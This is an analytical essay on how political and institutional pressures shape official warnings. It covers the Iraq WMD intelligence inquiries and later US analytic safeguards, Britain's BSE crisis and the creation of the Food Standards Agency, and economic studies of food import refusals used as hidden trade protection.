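Tony Blair's government had published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. The prime minister's office worked on it with the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials whose assessments normally circulate only inside government. In his July 2004 inquiry report, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, noted that putting the committee's name on the document helped Downing Street present it as objective (Salon, 2004).

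The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence came from a single line of reporting and probably concerned short-range battlefield weapons. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that the weapons could reach British bases in Cyprus.

Emails published during Lord Hutton's earlier inquiry show officials asking for changes. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out that one passage said Iraq "may" be able to act within 45 minutes, which was weaker than the summary. John Scarlett, who chaired the intelligence committee, replied that he had tightened the language. Blair's chief of staff objected to a sentence saying Saddam would use such weapons if he believed his regime was under threat, because it implied that an attack on Iraq would create the danger. Scarlett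 removed the condition.

Hutton accepted that Scarlett had been free to refuse, but thought the prime minister's wish for a strong document might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues to use firmer wording than usual.

Butler judged that the dossier "went to (although not beyond) the outer limits" of the intelligence (PBS, 2004). He found it a serious weakness that the committee's warnings about thin evidence did not come through clearly (Disarmament Diplomacy). He also criticised the inclusion of the 45-minute claim (RFE/RL, 2004) because the drafters had not said what kind of weapon it referred to.

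Scientists on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff wanted more cautious wording about Iraq's chemical weapons, but their managers told them that a new and very secret report had settled the matter. The scientists could not see the report, which the intelligence service later withdrew. Their objections never reached the public, because the British system had no equivalent of the American footnote in a published document.

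### What the inquiries found about pressure

The Senate committee found no evidence that officials tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times from September 2001 to February 2003, and those who briefed him said he asked questions and listened. Analysts at the CIA, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the State Department gave similar answers.

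Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians and described the failings as collective, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The American commission of 2005, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure" (OnTheIssues, 2005). It added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism (quoted in full in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*).

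Three inquiries reached the same answer, which is substantial evidence against direct orders, but each had limits. The CIA refused to give the Senate committee drafts of the estimate's biological section or of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. Those drafts would have shown who changed what. The committee also put off examining how politicians had used the intelligence. When it finished that work in June 2008, it found that several of the administration's claims had lacked support in the intelligence available at the time (Crail, 2008, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). The Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence (Media Matters, 2006).

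The evidence behind the committee's finding was also more mixed than the finding suggested. The CIA's ombudsman, appointed in 1992 to hear complaints about politicisation, interviewed about 24 people over a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. About half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration, and several others implied it. All of them firmly denied that anyone had pushed them to a conclusion they did not accept. Some thought the constant questioning wasted their time, while others thought it had led them to evidence they had missed.

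### Orders and anticipation

A politician can order analysts to change an assessment, which usually leaves a witness or an email. Analysts can also work out what their superiors want to hear, and then choose firmer words, drop an unwelcome subject or stop arguing. They can then truthfully tell an investigator that nobody asked for a change. Critics argued that the inquiries looked for orders and missed the changes analysts made without being asked. Slate complained that the Silberman-Robb commission counted only a policymaker's explicit demand as politicisation.

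According to the inquiries' files, a Pentagon intelligence analyst once told a senior official that Israeli forces had "assassinated" militant leaders. The official said the word was very sensitive. The analyst brought in Israeli newspaper articles that used it, but he never used it again in a briefing. The analyst also said that colleagues generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, though he could not name an assessment of Iraq that had changed as a result.

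The Energy Department's mixed position is more important, because it concerned the nuclear programme directly. If the tubes were for rockets, most of the case for a revived nuclear programme disappeared, yet the department still endorsed the conclusion that the programme had been revived. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that this position had "made sense politically but not substantively", a remark that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted. The department's endorsement created a three-to-one majority among the four main analytic agencies, which might otherwise have split evenly.

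Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that the inquiries in both countries had misunderstood what happened. He wrote that leaders are most likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over opponents at home. Intelligence helps them do this because the public assumes secret agencies know more than anyone else. Leaders can pressure analysts directly, or indirectly by repeating questions and making their preferences known. Rovner compared Iraq with earlier disputes, including those over American estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967 and of Soviet missiles in 1969.

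Rovner's account fits the timing of the Iraq estimate. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents, but in October 2002 they wrote that it had biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that such shifts suggest undue influence but do not prove it. Three Democratic senators wrote in an addition to the committee's report that the errors all went in the same direction. If analysts had merely been careless, some errors should have made Iraq look less dangerous.

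But a shared assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons would also push every error in the same direction. That assumption predated the campaign for war. The informant on mobile laboratories began to alarm analysts in 2000, when Clinton was president. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons.

Jervis's other objection is harder to answer. If pressure explained the errors, the worst ones should have been about Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, where the pressure was heaviest, but the analysts largely held firm on that subject. Pentagon policy staff criticised the CIA's work, persuaded its director to delay a paper, and in August 2002 took part in a meeting to revise it. The analysts accepted some changes but kept their conclusions.

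Most plausibly, politics made the belief in Iraq's weapons harder to question but did not create it. Rovner argues that this mattered most after UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and failed to find weapons, when the agencies had reason to reconsider and did not. An email sent the day before Powell's speech in February 2003 supports this reading. Replying to a colleague's doubts about the informant on mobile laboratories, a CIA official wrote that the war would happen whatever the informant had said, and that the "Powers That Be" probably had little interest in whether he knew what he was talking about. The official did add that they owed somebody a warning.

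### The safeguards that followed

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, and moved the National Intelligence Council under the new director. The law requires the director to make someone responsible for checking that finished analysis is objective, timely, based on all available sources and independent of political considerations. The director must also appoint someone, usually called the analytic ombudsman, to hear analysts' complaints about politicisation. The ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate and open inquiries.

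Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgements. The 2015 version assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) and "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts must state separately how much confidence they have in the evidence. The directive also forbids them to let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence a judgement.

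These rules would have caught several faults in the Iraq estimate. An analyst could not have written that Iraq "has" biological weapons without explaining why the judgement had changed since 2000 and how much of it rested on one informant. But the rules apply to analysts, so a president or a press office can still drop the caveats afterwards.

In Britain, Butler recommended that future chairs of the Joint Intelligence Committee be "demonstrably beyond influence", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. He suggested that the post should probably be the chair's last, so that they would have no promotion to hope for.

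### An unwelcome estimate on Iran

The new system faced a test in 2007. President George W. Bush's administration was pressing other countries to punish Iran for its nuclear programme, and in October Bush linked the prospect of an Iranian bomb to a third world war. In an estimate completed in November, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier they had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to build such weapons.

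The agencies had delayed the estimate to examine new intelligence that arrived that summer. They included a guide to their terms and a comparison with the 2005 judgements. They noted that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. The government published the main judgements in December 2007, although the director of national intelligence had decided only weeks earlier that such judgements should normally stay secret.

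Bush later wrote in a memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action, and wondered whether the agencies had overcorrected for their mistakes on Iraq. John Bolton, a former official in the administration, accused the drafters of pursuing a policy of their own. Critics had a fair complaint about the wording, because a footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on warheads and secret enrichment, which excluded Iran's open uranium enrichment. Enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, so a reader who saw only the first sentence could underestimate the danger. Thomas Fingar, who then led the National Intelligence Council, said the drafters had written the estimate for officials who already knew this and had not expected it to be published.

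The main finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some less organised work had continued until 2009. Fingar kept his post for another year. Analysts could contradict a president and keep their jobs, but it is unclear from this episode how much the new rules contributed, because the humiliation over Iraq had given everyone a strong reason to be careful.

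Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, examined analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 presidential election and reported to the Senate in January 2021. He found that political appointees had changed or delayed material on Russia, and that some China analysts had been reluctant to put forward their work because they disliked the administration's policies and did not want to support them. Analysts' own politics can also distort an assessment, even without pressure from superiors.

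### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The act applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an invasion. Trump's proclamation therefore claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela.

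*The New York Times* revealed a few days after the proclamation became public that the intelligence agencies had already reached a different conclusion in February. Joe Kent, chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked the National Intelligence Council to look again. In an email in early April he called for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. Investigators of the Iraq estimate had looked for this kind of evidence and not found it.

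The analysts did not change their main conclusion. Their memorandum of 7 April stated that the Maduro government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partially dissented because its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the memorandum through a records request and published it on 5 May. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and its deputy head, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

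Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Officials alleged that Collins was biased against the administration but published no evidence. The timing and Kent's email make the memorandum the most likely reason, though no document states this.

The motive for another dismissal that year is less certain. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a preliminary assessment that the press obtained within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months. The agency's analysts had low confidence in that figure, and the CIA's director soon cited newer evidence that rebuilding would take years. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him but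 gave no detailed reason, and Hegseth dismissed two other senior officers at the same time.

The rules of 2004 and 2007 protected the text about Venezuela but not the people responsible for it. The council's leaders served at the director's discretion, and the ombudsman worked in the director's office and could not reverse a dismissal. Analysts who saw what happened to Collins could tell which conclusions were risky without being given an order. If they now soften an unwelcome judgement, an investigator will probably find no evidence that anyone told them to.

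Political leaders can also use the standards against past work. In February 2026 the CIA announced that it was withdrawing or revising 19 assessments from the previous decade because they fell short of its requirements for impartiality. Some of these changes may have been justified, but the agency made only a few of the 19 assessments public, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied the same test to assessments that the administration liked.

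## Food safety warnings: mad cow disease and Britain's Food Standards Agency

Until 2000, Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) both promoted the farming industry and ran much of the country's food safety policy. These two jobs could conflict even without pressure from a prime minister or foreign ally. The conflict became serious after government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle in November 1986. For years ministers and officials told the public that British beef was safe, but on 20 March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

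A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips examined the evidence for more than two years and rejected the obvious explanation, that the ministry was protecting farmers.

### A new disease in cattle

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Most scientists think a misfolded protein causes it by making normal proteins in the brain misfold too. The disease spread through cattle feed that manufacturers made from the remains of other cattle. Infected cows usually look healthy for several years, so thousands were already carrying the disease when vets noticed the first cases. People who eat infected tissue, especially brain or spinal cord, can develop a fatal illness called variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

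Nobody knew of the human illness in the 1980s, but the government limited what outsiders could learn about the disease in cattle. In the first half of 1987, the State Veterinary Service kept its staff from releasing information about the disease, which slowed efforts to find out how far it had spread. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister Nick Brown told MPs that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link to human health. The ministers did not tell the public. Brown was a Labour minister describing the record of a Conservative government, though he said he was keeping to Phillips's findings.

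### How a cautious judgement became a reassurance

In April 1988 ministers appointed a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise them on the risks to animals and people. Its members reasoned largely by analogy with scrapie, a sheep disease. BSE looked like scrapie in cattle, and people had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm. In February 1989 they concluded that the risk to humans appeared remote, but added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

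Readers need both statements because "remote" describes the probability of harm and the caveat describes its size. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1% chance that BSE could infect people and that 100,000 people would die if it did. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, enough to justify costly precautions and a frank warning. Someone who heard only "remote" would see little reason for either.

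Ministers soon stopped repeating the caveat. On 16 February 1989, after they had received the report but before they published it, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told Parliament that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans" (Hansard 1989). This was true but meant little, because related brain diseases can take a decade or more to appear in people and nobody could have expected human cases yet. A few weeks later, the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, told MPs that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health (Hansard 1989). In another answer in June, he reduced the finding to the statement that the working party "regarded the risk to humans as remote" (Hansard 1989).

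In that June answer MacGregor described the government's planned ban on cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal in human food as a matter of "extreme prudence". The ban took effect in November 1989 and probably saved more lives than any other measure. But officials had not told the people who had to carry it out that lives might depend on it. Slaughterhouse workers who believed beef was safe anyway had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, and unannounced inspections in 1995 found widespread failures.

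The government's message changed little after new evidence emerged. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which weakened the comparison with scrapie because cats were not known to catch it. The government's chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat British beef safely. That month the new agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press cameras. Southwood's 1989 judgement remained the basis of government policy until March 1996, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

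### Caution inside the working party

The working party had softened its own warning before ministers simplified it. In a private letter of July 1989, Southwood told another expert that injections containing serum from British cattle carried a "moderately high" risk of infecting people, as Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reported. Manufacturers used such serum in vaccines and other medicines until 1991. Southwood later admitted that the published report had played down this danger. The group had feared that a stronger warning would scare people away from established vaccines and cause unnecessary deaths, according to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept 'played down BSE threat'* (1999).

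The fear was reasonable, because measles and whooping cough kill children, and in 1989 nobody had shown that BSE could kill anyone. But the group factored the harm of alarming the public into its risk estimate, and readers could not tell. It could have published the higher estimate and explained why parents should still have their children vaccinated. The Independent quoted Phillips's lesson that advisory committees should not water down a risk assessment because they are anxious about alarming the public.

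Concern about public spending may also have influenced the group. Southwood told the inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the ministry's most senior official, had said before the work began that he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews denied this and said there was no record of any such remark.

### The cost in lives and trade

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that scientists had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) in unusually young patients, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. A week later the European Commission banned all exports of British beef. By October 2002 vCJD had killed 110 people, according to European Sources Online's *BSE* (2002). The British total eventually reached 178.

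Britain had about 58 million people in the mid-1990s, so the disease killed roughly one in every 325,000. The danger of eating beef turned out to be remote for any one person. But Southwood's group had said the chance of BSE affecting people at all was remote, and that was wrong. Deaths were few partly because of the offal ban and luck, since the agent could have passed more easily from cattle to people.

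The beef trade suffered far more than it would have from an early warning of a possible risk, though nobody can say how much more. Before the ban, British farmers exported 274,000 tonnes of beef a year, worth about £520 million, and France bought nearly half of it by value. After the European Union (EU) allowed exports to resume in 1999, they ran at only about 500 tonnes a year. By late 2002 Britain had slaughtered about 4.5 million cattle to stop the disease and spent nearly £2 billion on compensation and disposal.

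### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) opens with the deaths and the misery of farming families but judges the officials fairly mildly. Phillips and the two other members thought most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 deserved credit. They considered the government's precautions sensible, though often late and poorly enforced. They also thought many officials had not taken enough care because they did not really believe BSE could kill people.

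The inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers, and that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government announced the probable link in 1996, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it told them about other risks too.

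Southwood, who had been involved, however, judged in *'Too secret...too late'* that the ministry had been "too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry". He blamed this attitude for the secrecy, the late start and the over-optimistic reading of scientific advice. His view is compatible with the inquiry's finding that there was no policy of favouring industry, because officials can be soft on an industry they work with every day without adopting such a policy. A policy is also easier to look for in documents than a habit of mind.

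A beef scare would have hurt farmers as well as alarmed consumers, so the evidence about beef doesn't fully separate the wish to protect farmers from the wish to avoid alarm. The vaccine episode separates them better because farmers had almost nothing at stake. Southwood's group still understated the risk because it thought a panic would kill people. In the threshold example from the first section, fear of causing alarm counts against issuing a warning, just as a wish to protect an ally does.

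The case is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from biased warnings, and not to trust a warning just because its authors are honest. Removing officials with ties to farming would not have helped much if their replacements had also feared a panic. An outsider could have caught the error in 1989 more reliably by comparing ministers' statements about the Southwood report with the report itself, which was public and contained the caveat.

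### The design of the Food Standards Agency

Work on a remedy began long before Phillips reported. In March 1997 the Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to propose a new food agency. James finished on 30 April, the day before Labour won the general election. The summary in the University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency* describes a system in which decisions were made in secret and, the public believed, controlled by political and industrial interests. James argued that more consumer education would not restore trust without "effective and clear structural change", and wanted the new agency to restore public confidence within three years.

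James's main proposal was to move responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new agency. The agency would report to Parliament through health ministers, and people from the food industry would be a minority on its governing body. In *The Food Standards Agency* (1998), a Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food policy paper that preceded the law, the government agreed that one body should not both protect consumers and promote business.

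The *Food Standards Act 1999* also lets the agency publish the advice it gives to ministers, subject to data protection and other laws. In the 1998 paper, ministers promised to explain their reasons to the public and Parliament whenever they rejected that advice. They kept the power to give the agency orders if it broke its guiding principles, but promised not to use it to block recommendations just because the government disliked them. The agency opened in April 2000, and its board has made its main decisions in public meetings.

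Publication alone would not have prevented the errors of 1989, because the government had published the whole Southwood report. No official body had both the duty and the standing to correct a minister who quoted half of it. The agency has that role because the law requires it to keep the public "adequately informed" about food risks. But the agency's principles in the 1998 paper also included avoiding "unjustified alarm", and Phillips later found that fear of such alarm had led officials astray.

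### Trust and the cuts of 2010

A survey of six European countries in 2002, two years after the agency opened, allows a rough test of James's three-year target for restoring confidence. Unni Kjærnes, Mark Harvey and Alan Warde, who analysed the survey in *Trust in Food* (2007), found that British people expressed more trust in the safety of food than Germans, Italians or Portuguese did, although Britain had suffered by far the worst BSE epidemic. In the agency's own more recent surveys, most people who know about it have said they trust it.

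It is hard to say how much of this the agency caused. The number of sick cattle had been falling since 1993, so British confidence might have recovered anyway. Trust also doesn't show that the warnings are accurate, since many people trusted the agriculture ministry's reassurances until 1996.

The reform also left much of the old ministry alone. In 2001 Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the Phillips Inquiry, complained that the officials fighting an epidemic of foot and mouth disease in livestock had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. Just Food reported that he feared the inquiry's volumes would become a "£26m doorstop". In June 2001 the government abolished MAFF and gave its farming work to a new environment and food department, Defra.

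The agency lost some of its responsibilities in 2010. It had promoted red, amber and green labels for fat, sugar and salt, which many large food companies opposed. Soon after taking office, a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats moved nutrition policy in England to the health department, and labelling rules unrelated to safety to Defra, which also looked after the interests of farmers and food companies. Ministers said this would cut duplication. The timing made critics suspect that the food industry had influenced the decision, but the agency's opponents could argue that diet was never a matter for a food safety regulator.

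The agency kept its legal power to publish advice, but the power was of little use on subjects it no longer handled. In 2013, after inspectors had found horsemeat in products sold as beef, the National Audit Office reported that the 2010 changes had confused local authorities and companies about who was responsible for what. Ministers could therefore reduce the agency's influence without censoring it, by moving some of its responsibilities elsewhere.

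The Food Standards Agency kept responsibility for food safety, and it still gives public advice on it even when trade is at stake. Its *Section 42 advice* (2022) is one example. A 2020 law requires the government to report to Parliament on whether a new trade agreement would maintain British protections for health, animals and the environment. The agency and its Scottish counterpart sent the trade department their advice on this question, and the government published it, so anyone can compare the advice with what ministers say about the deal.

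### Two groups of scientists and one ban on beef

France also created an independent food agency after the BSE crisis, and within months the agency became part of a dispute with Britain. From 1 August 1999 the EU allowed Britain to export beef again under strict conditions. The cattle had to be between six and 30 months old and have a complete record of their movements, and their mothers had to have shown no sign of BSE and lived at least six months after the birth. France refused to let the beef in.

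According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2001), the French agency, AFSSA, advised on 30 September 1999 that cattle might be catching BSE by an unknown third route, besides feed and their mothers. It added that the disease incubates for so long that nobody had the data to show that the British conditions were adequate. The European Commission passed this advice to its own specialists on such diseases, who could not agree about it. A more senior panel, the Scientific Steering Committee, then decided there was no reason to change its earlier approval. BSE was still declining in Britain, so a new route of infection seemed unlikely.

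The two bodies had partly answered different questions. The Steering Committee judged that the risk from approved British beef was at least comparable to the risk from beef in other EU countries. AFSSA looked at whether any risk remained, and in December it described the remaining risks as "plausible but not currently quantifiable". Both statements could be correct, and a government would quote whichever one supported its position on importing the beef.

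AFSSA's December advice left the decision on the ban to ministers. It discussed what extra controls would achieve if the authorities lifted the ban, but did not recommend keeping it. Two days later the prime minister's office cited the agency's conclusions and announced that France could not lift the ban. French law required ministers to consult AFSSA before changing the rules, but the decision was theirs, and an independent opinion made it easier to defend. MacGregor had also relied on Southwood's independence, but to reassure the public rather than to justify caution.

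In December 2001 the court declared the French refusal unlawful for correctly labelled beef from 30 December 1999 onwards. It also found the EU's rules for resuming exports "unclear", as Frost (2001) reported for Reuters, and made the Commission share the costs of the case. France's concern about tracing had some basis, because the EU had no reliable system for following the beef once it crossed several borders. The French government still would not act on the ruling until after the general election of June 2002. In September AFSSA announced that British beef would no longer reduce the safety of French consumers. On 2 October the government said it would lift the ban, and it never paid a fine.

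The delay until after the election strongly suggests that politics influenced the ban, but it does not show that politics influenced AFSSA's science. A new agency would probably have been cautious after a recent disaster in a neighbouring country, even if France had raised no cattle. The Commission also had an interest, because it wanted to defend the single European market. Outsiders would have needed to see how each body reached its conclusions, including the split among the specialists, to judge whether such interests had affected either assessment.

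### The European Food Safety Authority

In January 2002 the EU adopted a law creating the European Food Safety Authority. Its scientists assess risks and publish their opinions, and the Commission and member governments then decide what to do. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* treats the French case as an example of the conflicts between national and European scientists that the new authority might help settle.

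Britain's reform took food safety away from the department that promoted farming, but let the new Food Standards Agency both assess risks and help to manage them. The EU's reform instead separated the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who manage it.

| Body | Assesses food risks | Decides or proposes measures | Promotes the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| British agriculture ministry before 2000 | Yes, with outside committees | Yes | Yes |
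| Food Standards Agency | Yes, with outside committees | Yes | No |
| European Food Safety Authority | Yes | No | No |

The European law also covers disagreements like the one over British beef. If the authority and a national agency differ on a substantial scientific point, they must either resolve it or publish a joint document that sets out the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data. In 1999 such a document would not have forced France to buy the beef, but it would have shown that the French and European scientists disagreed mainly about how much weight to give a route of infection that nobody had demonstrated.

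Since Britain left the EU, the Food Standards Agency has both assessed the safety of new foods and advised ministers on whether to approve them.

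## Food import refusals: testing for hidden trade protection

Food agencies can warn about a product or stop it at the border. Refusing a foreign shipment protects consumers if the food is unsafe, but it also protects domestic producers from a competitor whether or not the food is safe. Several governments publish lists of refused shipments, so economists have been able to look for political influence across thousands of decisions.

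### How American inspectors refuse a shipment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks most imported food, while the Department of Agriculture handles meat, poultry and processed egg products. An importer files a notice with customs, and FDA staff review the paperwork and either release the shipment or hold it for examination. In most examinations, an inspector at the port judges the goods mainly by appearance and smell. In the others, a laboratory tests a sample. An importer whose goods fail can contest the finding or fix the fault, for example by correcting a label. Otherwise the importer must export or destroy the goods, usually within about 90 days.

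The FDA must prove that an American product breaks the rules to keep it off the market, but it can refuse imported food that only appears to break them. According to *Reputation Matters* (Jouanjean, Maur and Shepherd, 2011), officials may base a refusal on a producer's past record or on reports from other countries, without physical evidence. They may also issue an import alert, after which staff automatically detain a product from a given firm or country until the importer shows that it is safe. Three-quarters of the alerts in force in 2009 were more than ten years old.

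The lower standard had a practical justification, because until 2011 the FDA could not inspect foreign factories. But officials have a lot of discretion in applying it and in choosing which shipments to inspect. The FDA physically examines only 1 to 2% of food shipments. Suppose two countries each send 10,000 shipments a year, and 5% of each country's shipments are faulty. If inspectors open 1% of the first country's shipments and 4% of the second's, they will find about 5 faulty shipments from the first and 20 from the second. Every refusal would be justified, but the second country would have four times as many refusals even though its food is no worse.

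Nobody eats refused food, so researchers cannot compare warnings with later harm. A better test would be the share of inspected shipments that fail. If officials inspect more of one country's shipments without good reason, a smaller share of those inspected should fail. But the FDA's public list contains only refusals, so researchers have instead tested whether refusals rise and fall with factors that do not make food more dangerous.

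### Lobbying, jobs and reputation

Baylis, Martens and Nogueira (2009) were the first to test American refusals for hidden trade protection, using data from 1998 to 2004. According to Jouanjean and colleagues' summary, refusals were more common where the domestic industry lobbied more, where American employment was falling, and where the United States had taken action against cheap imports. These are signs of demand for protection rather than of contaminated food. But a surge of cheap food from new suppliers could both reduce employment in the domestic industry and be a reason to inspect more.

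They found that experienced exporters faced more refusals than newcomers, even after allowing for how much they sold, which makes that explanation less likely. The three researchers suspected that inspectors were concentrating on countries with past violations, and Jouanjean and colleagues later confirmed this for fish, fruit and vegetables between 1998 and 2008. A refusal in one year more than quadrupled the odds of another the next year. Refusals of the same product from neighbouring countries also made a refusal more likely.

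Inspecting past offenders more often is sensible, but it can preserve a political bias long after the politics have changed. When inspectors refuse a shipment as a favour to domestic farmers, they record a violation, which then becomes a reason to inspect the exporter's later shipments.

### Did American inspectors become stricter in the recession?

Tariffs are public and trade agreements limit them, so a government that wants to protect jobs in a recession might instead enforce its safety rules more strictly. Grundke and Moser (2019) concluded in *Hidden protectionism?* that American officials enforced product standards more strictly after the 2008 financial crisis, although the quality of imports had not fallen.

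Grundke and Moser's 2016 draft of *Hidden Protectionism?* matched FDA refusals of food, medicines, cosmetics and medical devices with imports in 93 product groups from 170 countries between 2002 and 2014. FDA inspections rose from under 140,000 in 2008 to nearly 280,000 in 2011. Between 2008 and 2012, refusals of goods from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were 4 to 6% higher than in other years. Refusals of goods from OECD members did not rise significantly. New safety rules did not explain the difference.

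Grundke and Moser also estimated how refusals affected trade. Simply comparing refusals with imports is misleading because inspectors look harder at products whose imports are growing, so the two rise together. They therefore followed the same product from the same country over time, and used earlier refusals to predict later ones. As a check, they added European warnings about the same products, since European officials have no reason to protect American producers. One version used only German warnings, because German inspectors rotate between product types, work in pairs and must declare outside jobs that could bias them.

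A 10% rise in refusals of a product from a given country cut imports of that product from that country by about 1.3% the following year. The loss came from refusals without a laboratory sample, affected only countries outside the OECD, and was largest in the crisis years. Grundke and Moser thought refusals without a sample were the most open to abuse because they depend on an officer's judgement.

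But inspectors can have evidence against a shipment without taking a sample. They can see that a certificate is missing, and goods under an import alert may be there because earlier samples failed. Congress also gave the FDA more money and powers after the crisis, and more inspectors find more faults. If inspectors followed past records, the extra inspections would fall mostly on poorer countries, whose goods already had far more refusals. Contaminated Chinese milk powder also made about 300,000 children ill in 2008, which gave officials a good reason to be stricter. The evidence that import quality held up does not show that shipments were as safe as before, because a product's general quality is a poor guide to whether a shipment carries salmonella.

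Grundke and Moser considered another innocent explanation, that inspectors worked harder because they feared losing their jobs, but argued that this would not explain why only poorer countries suffered. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 1.3% estimate is only weakly statistically significant, and the 2014 version of *Hidden Protectionism?*, which covered two fewer years and used a somewhat different method, put the effect at 3.2%. Grundke and Moser wrote that the results were consistent with hidden protection but did not prove it.

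### European fish

The European Union offers a cleaner test. Its members share food safety rules, but each country enforces them at its own border, and trade agreements cut tariffs at times unrelated to fish safety. If governments use safety checks to replace the protection that tariffs gave, warnings should increase after a tariff cut.

Baylis, Nogueira and colleagues (2022), in *Something fishy in seafood trade?*, found that health notifications against seafood imports rose when tariffs fell, even when the volume of trade stayed the same. The increase was largest for the less serious health reasons. The data covered 3,410 notifications between 2006 and 2018, according to Penn State's *Study examines if there is something 'fishy' happening with seafood imports*. Nearly 2,500 concerned low or medium hazards, such as faulty labels or spoilage, and about 950 concerned serious ones, such as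 salmonella or shellfish poison.

To separate safety from protection, the researchers included measures of risk such as the exporter's income, its earlier notifications and how quickly the product spoils. Riskier fish did attract more notifications, so the inspections reflected safety at least in part. An early version of the study, *Food Import Refusals* (Baylis, Nogueira and Pace, 2011), used trade agreements to isolate tariff changes that governments had not chosen with safety checks in mind. It covered 1998 to 2008, when a typical product sent from one country to another drew 0.014 notifications a year. The estimated changes in notifications linked to lower tariffs, market share, domestic fish production and American alerts ranged from 0.007 to 0.059.

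A tariff cut can also change who exports, which weakens this evidence. If it draws in new suppliers that have not learned European labelling rules, honest inspectors will find more minor faults even at the same total volume. The study also does not identify who caused the extra notifications. A minister might have asked for stricter checks, or port officials might have responded to complaints from local fishing companies.

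### Chinese refusals and political disputes

Governments can also use food inspections to punish another country. *The Politics of Rejection* (Kim, Perlman and Zeng, 2024) uses data on 25,449 Chinese refusals of food from 138 trading partners between 2011 and 2019. The researchers measured political tension using a database of news reports, counting only conflicts that involved military forces on either side and scoring them by severity. They checked whether refusals rose the month after tension did, allowing for outbreaks of animal disease and the amount of food each country sold to China.

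When a country's conflict score doubled, China refused 6.5 to 12.4% more of its food shipments than average. Tension affected how much China refused, but not whether it refused anything. This suggests that officials used existing routine inspections rather than starting new ones. The study compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences in food safety between countries cannot explain the result. But the software that classified the news events made some mistakes, and the evidence was weaker when the researchers analysed the logarithm of refusals.

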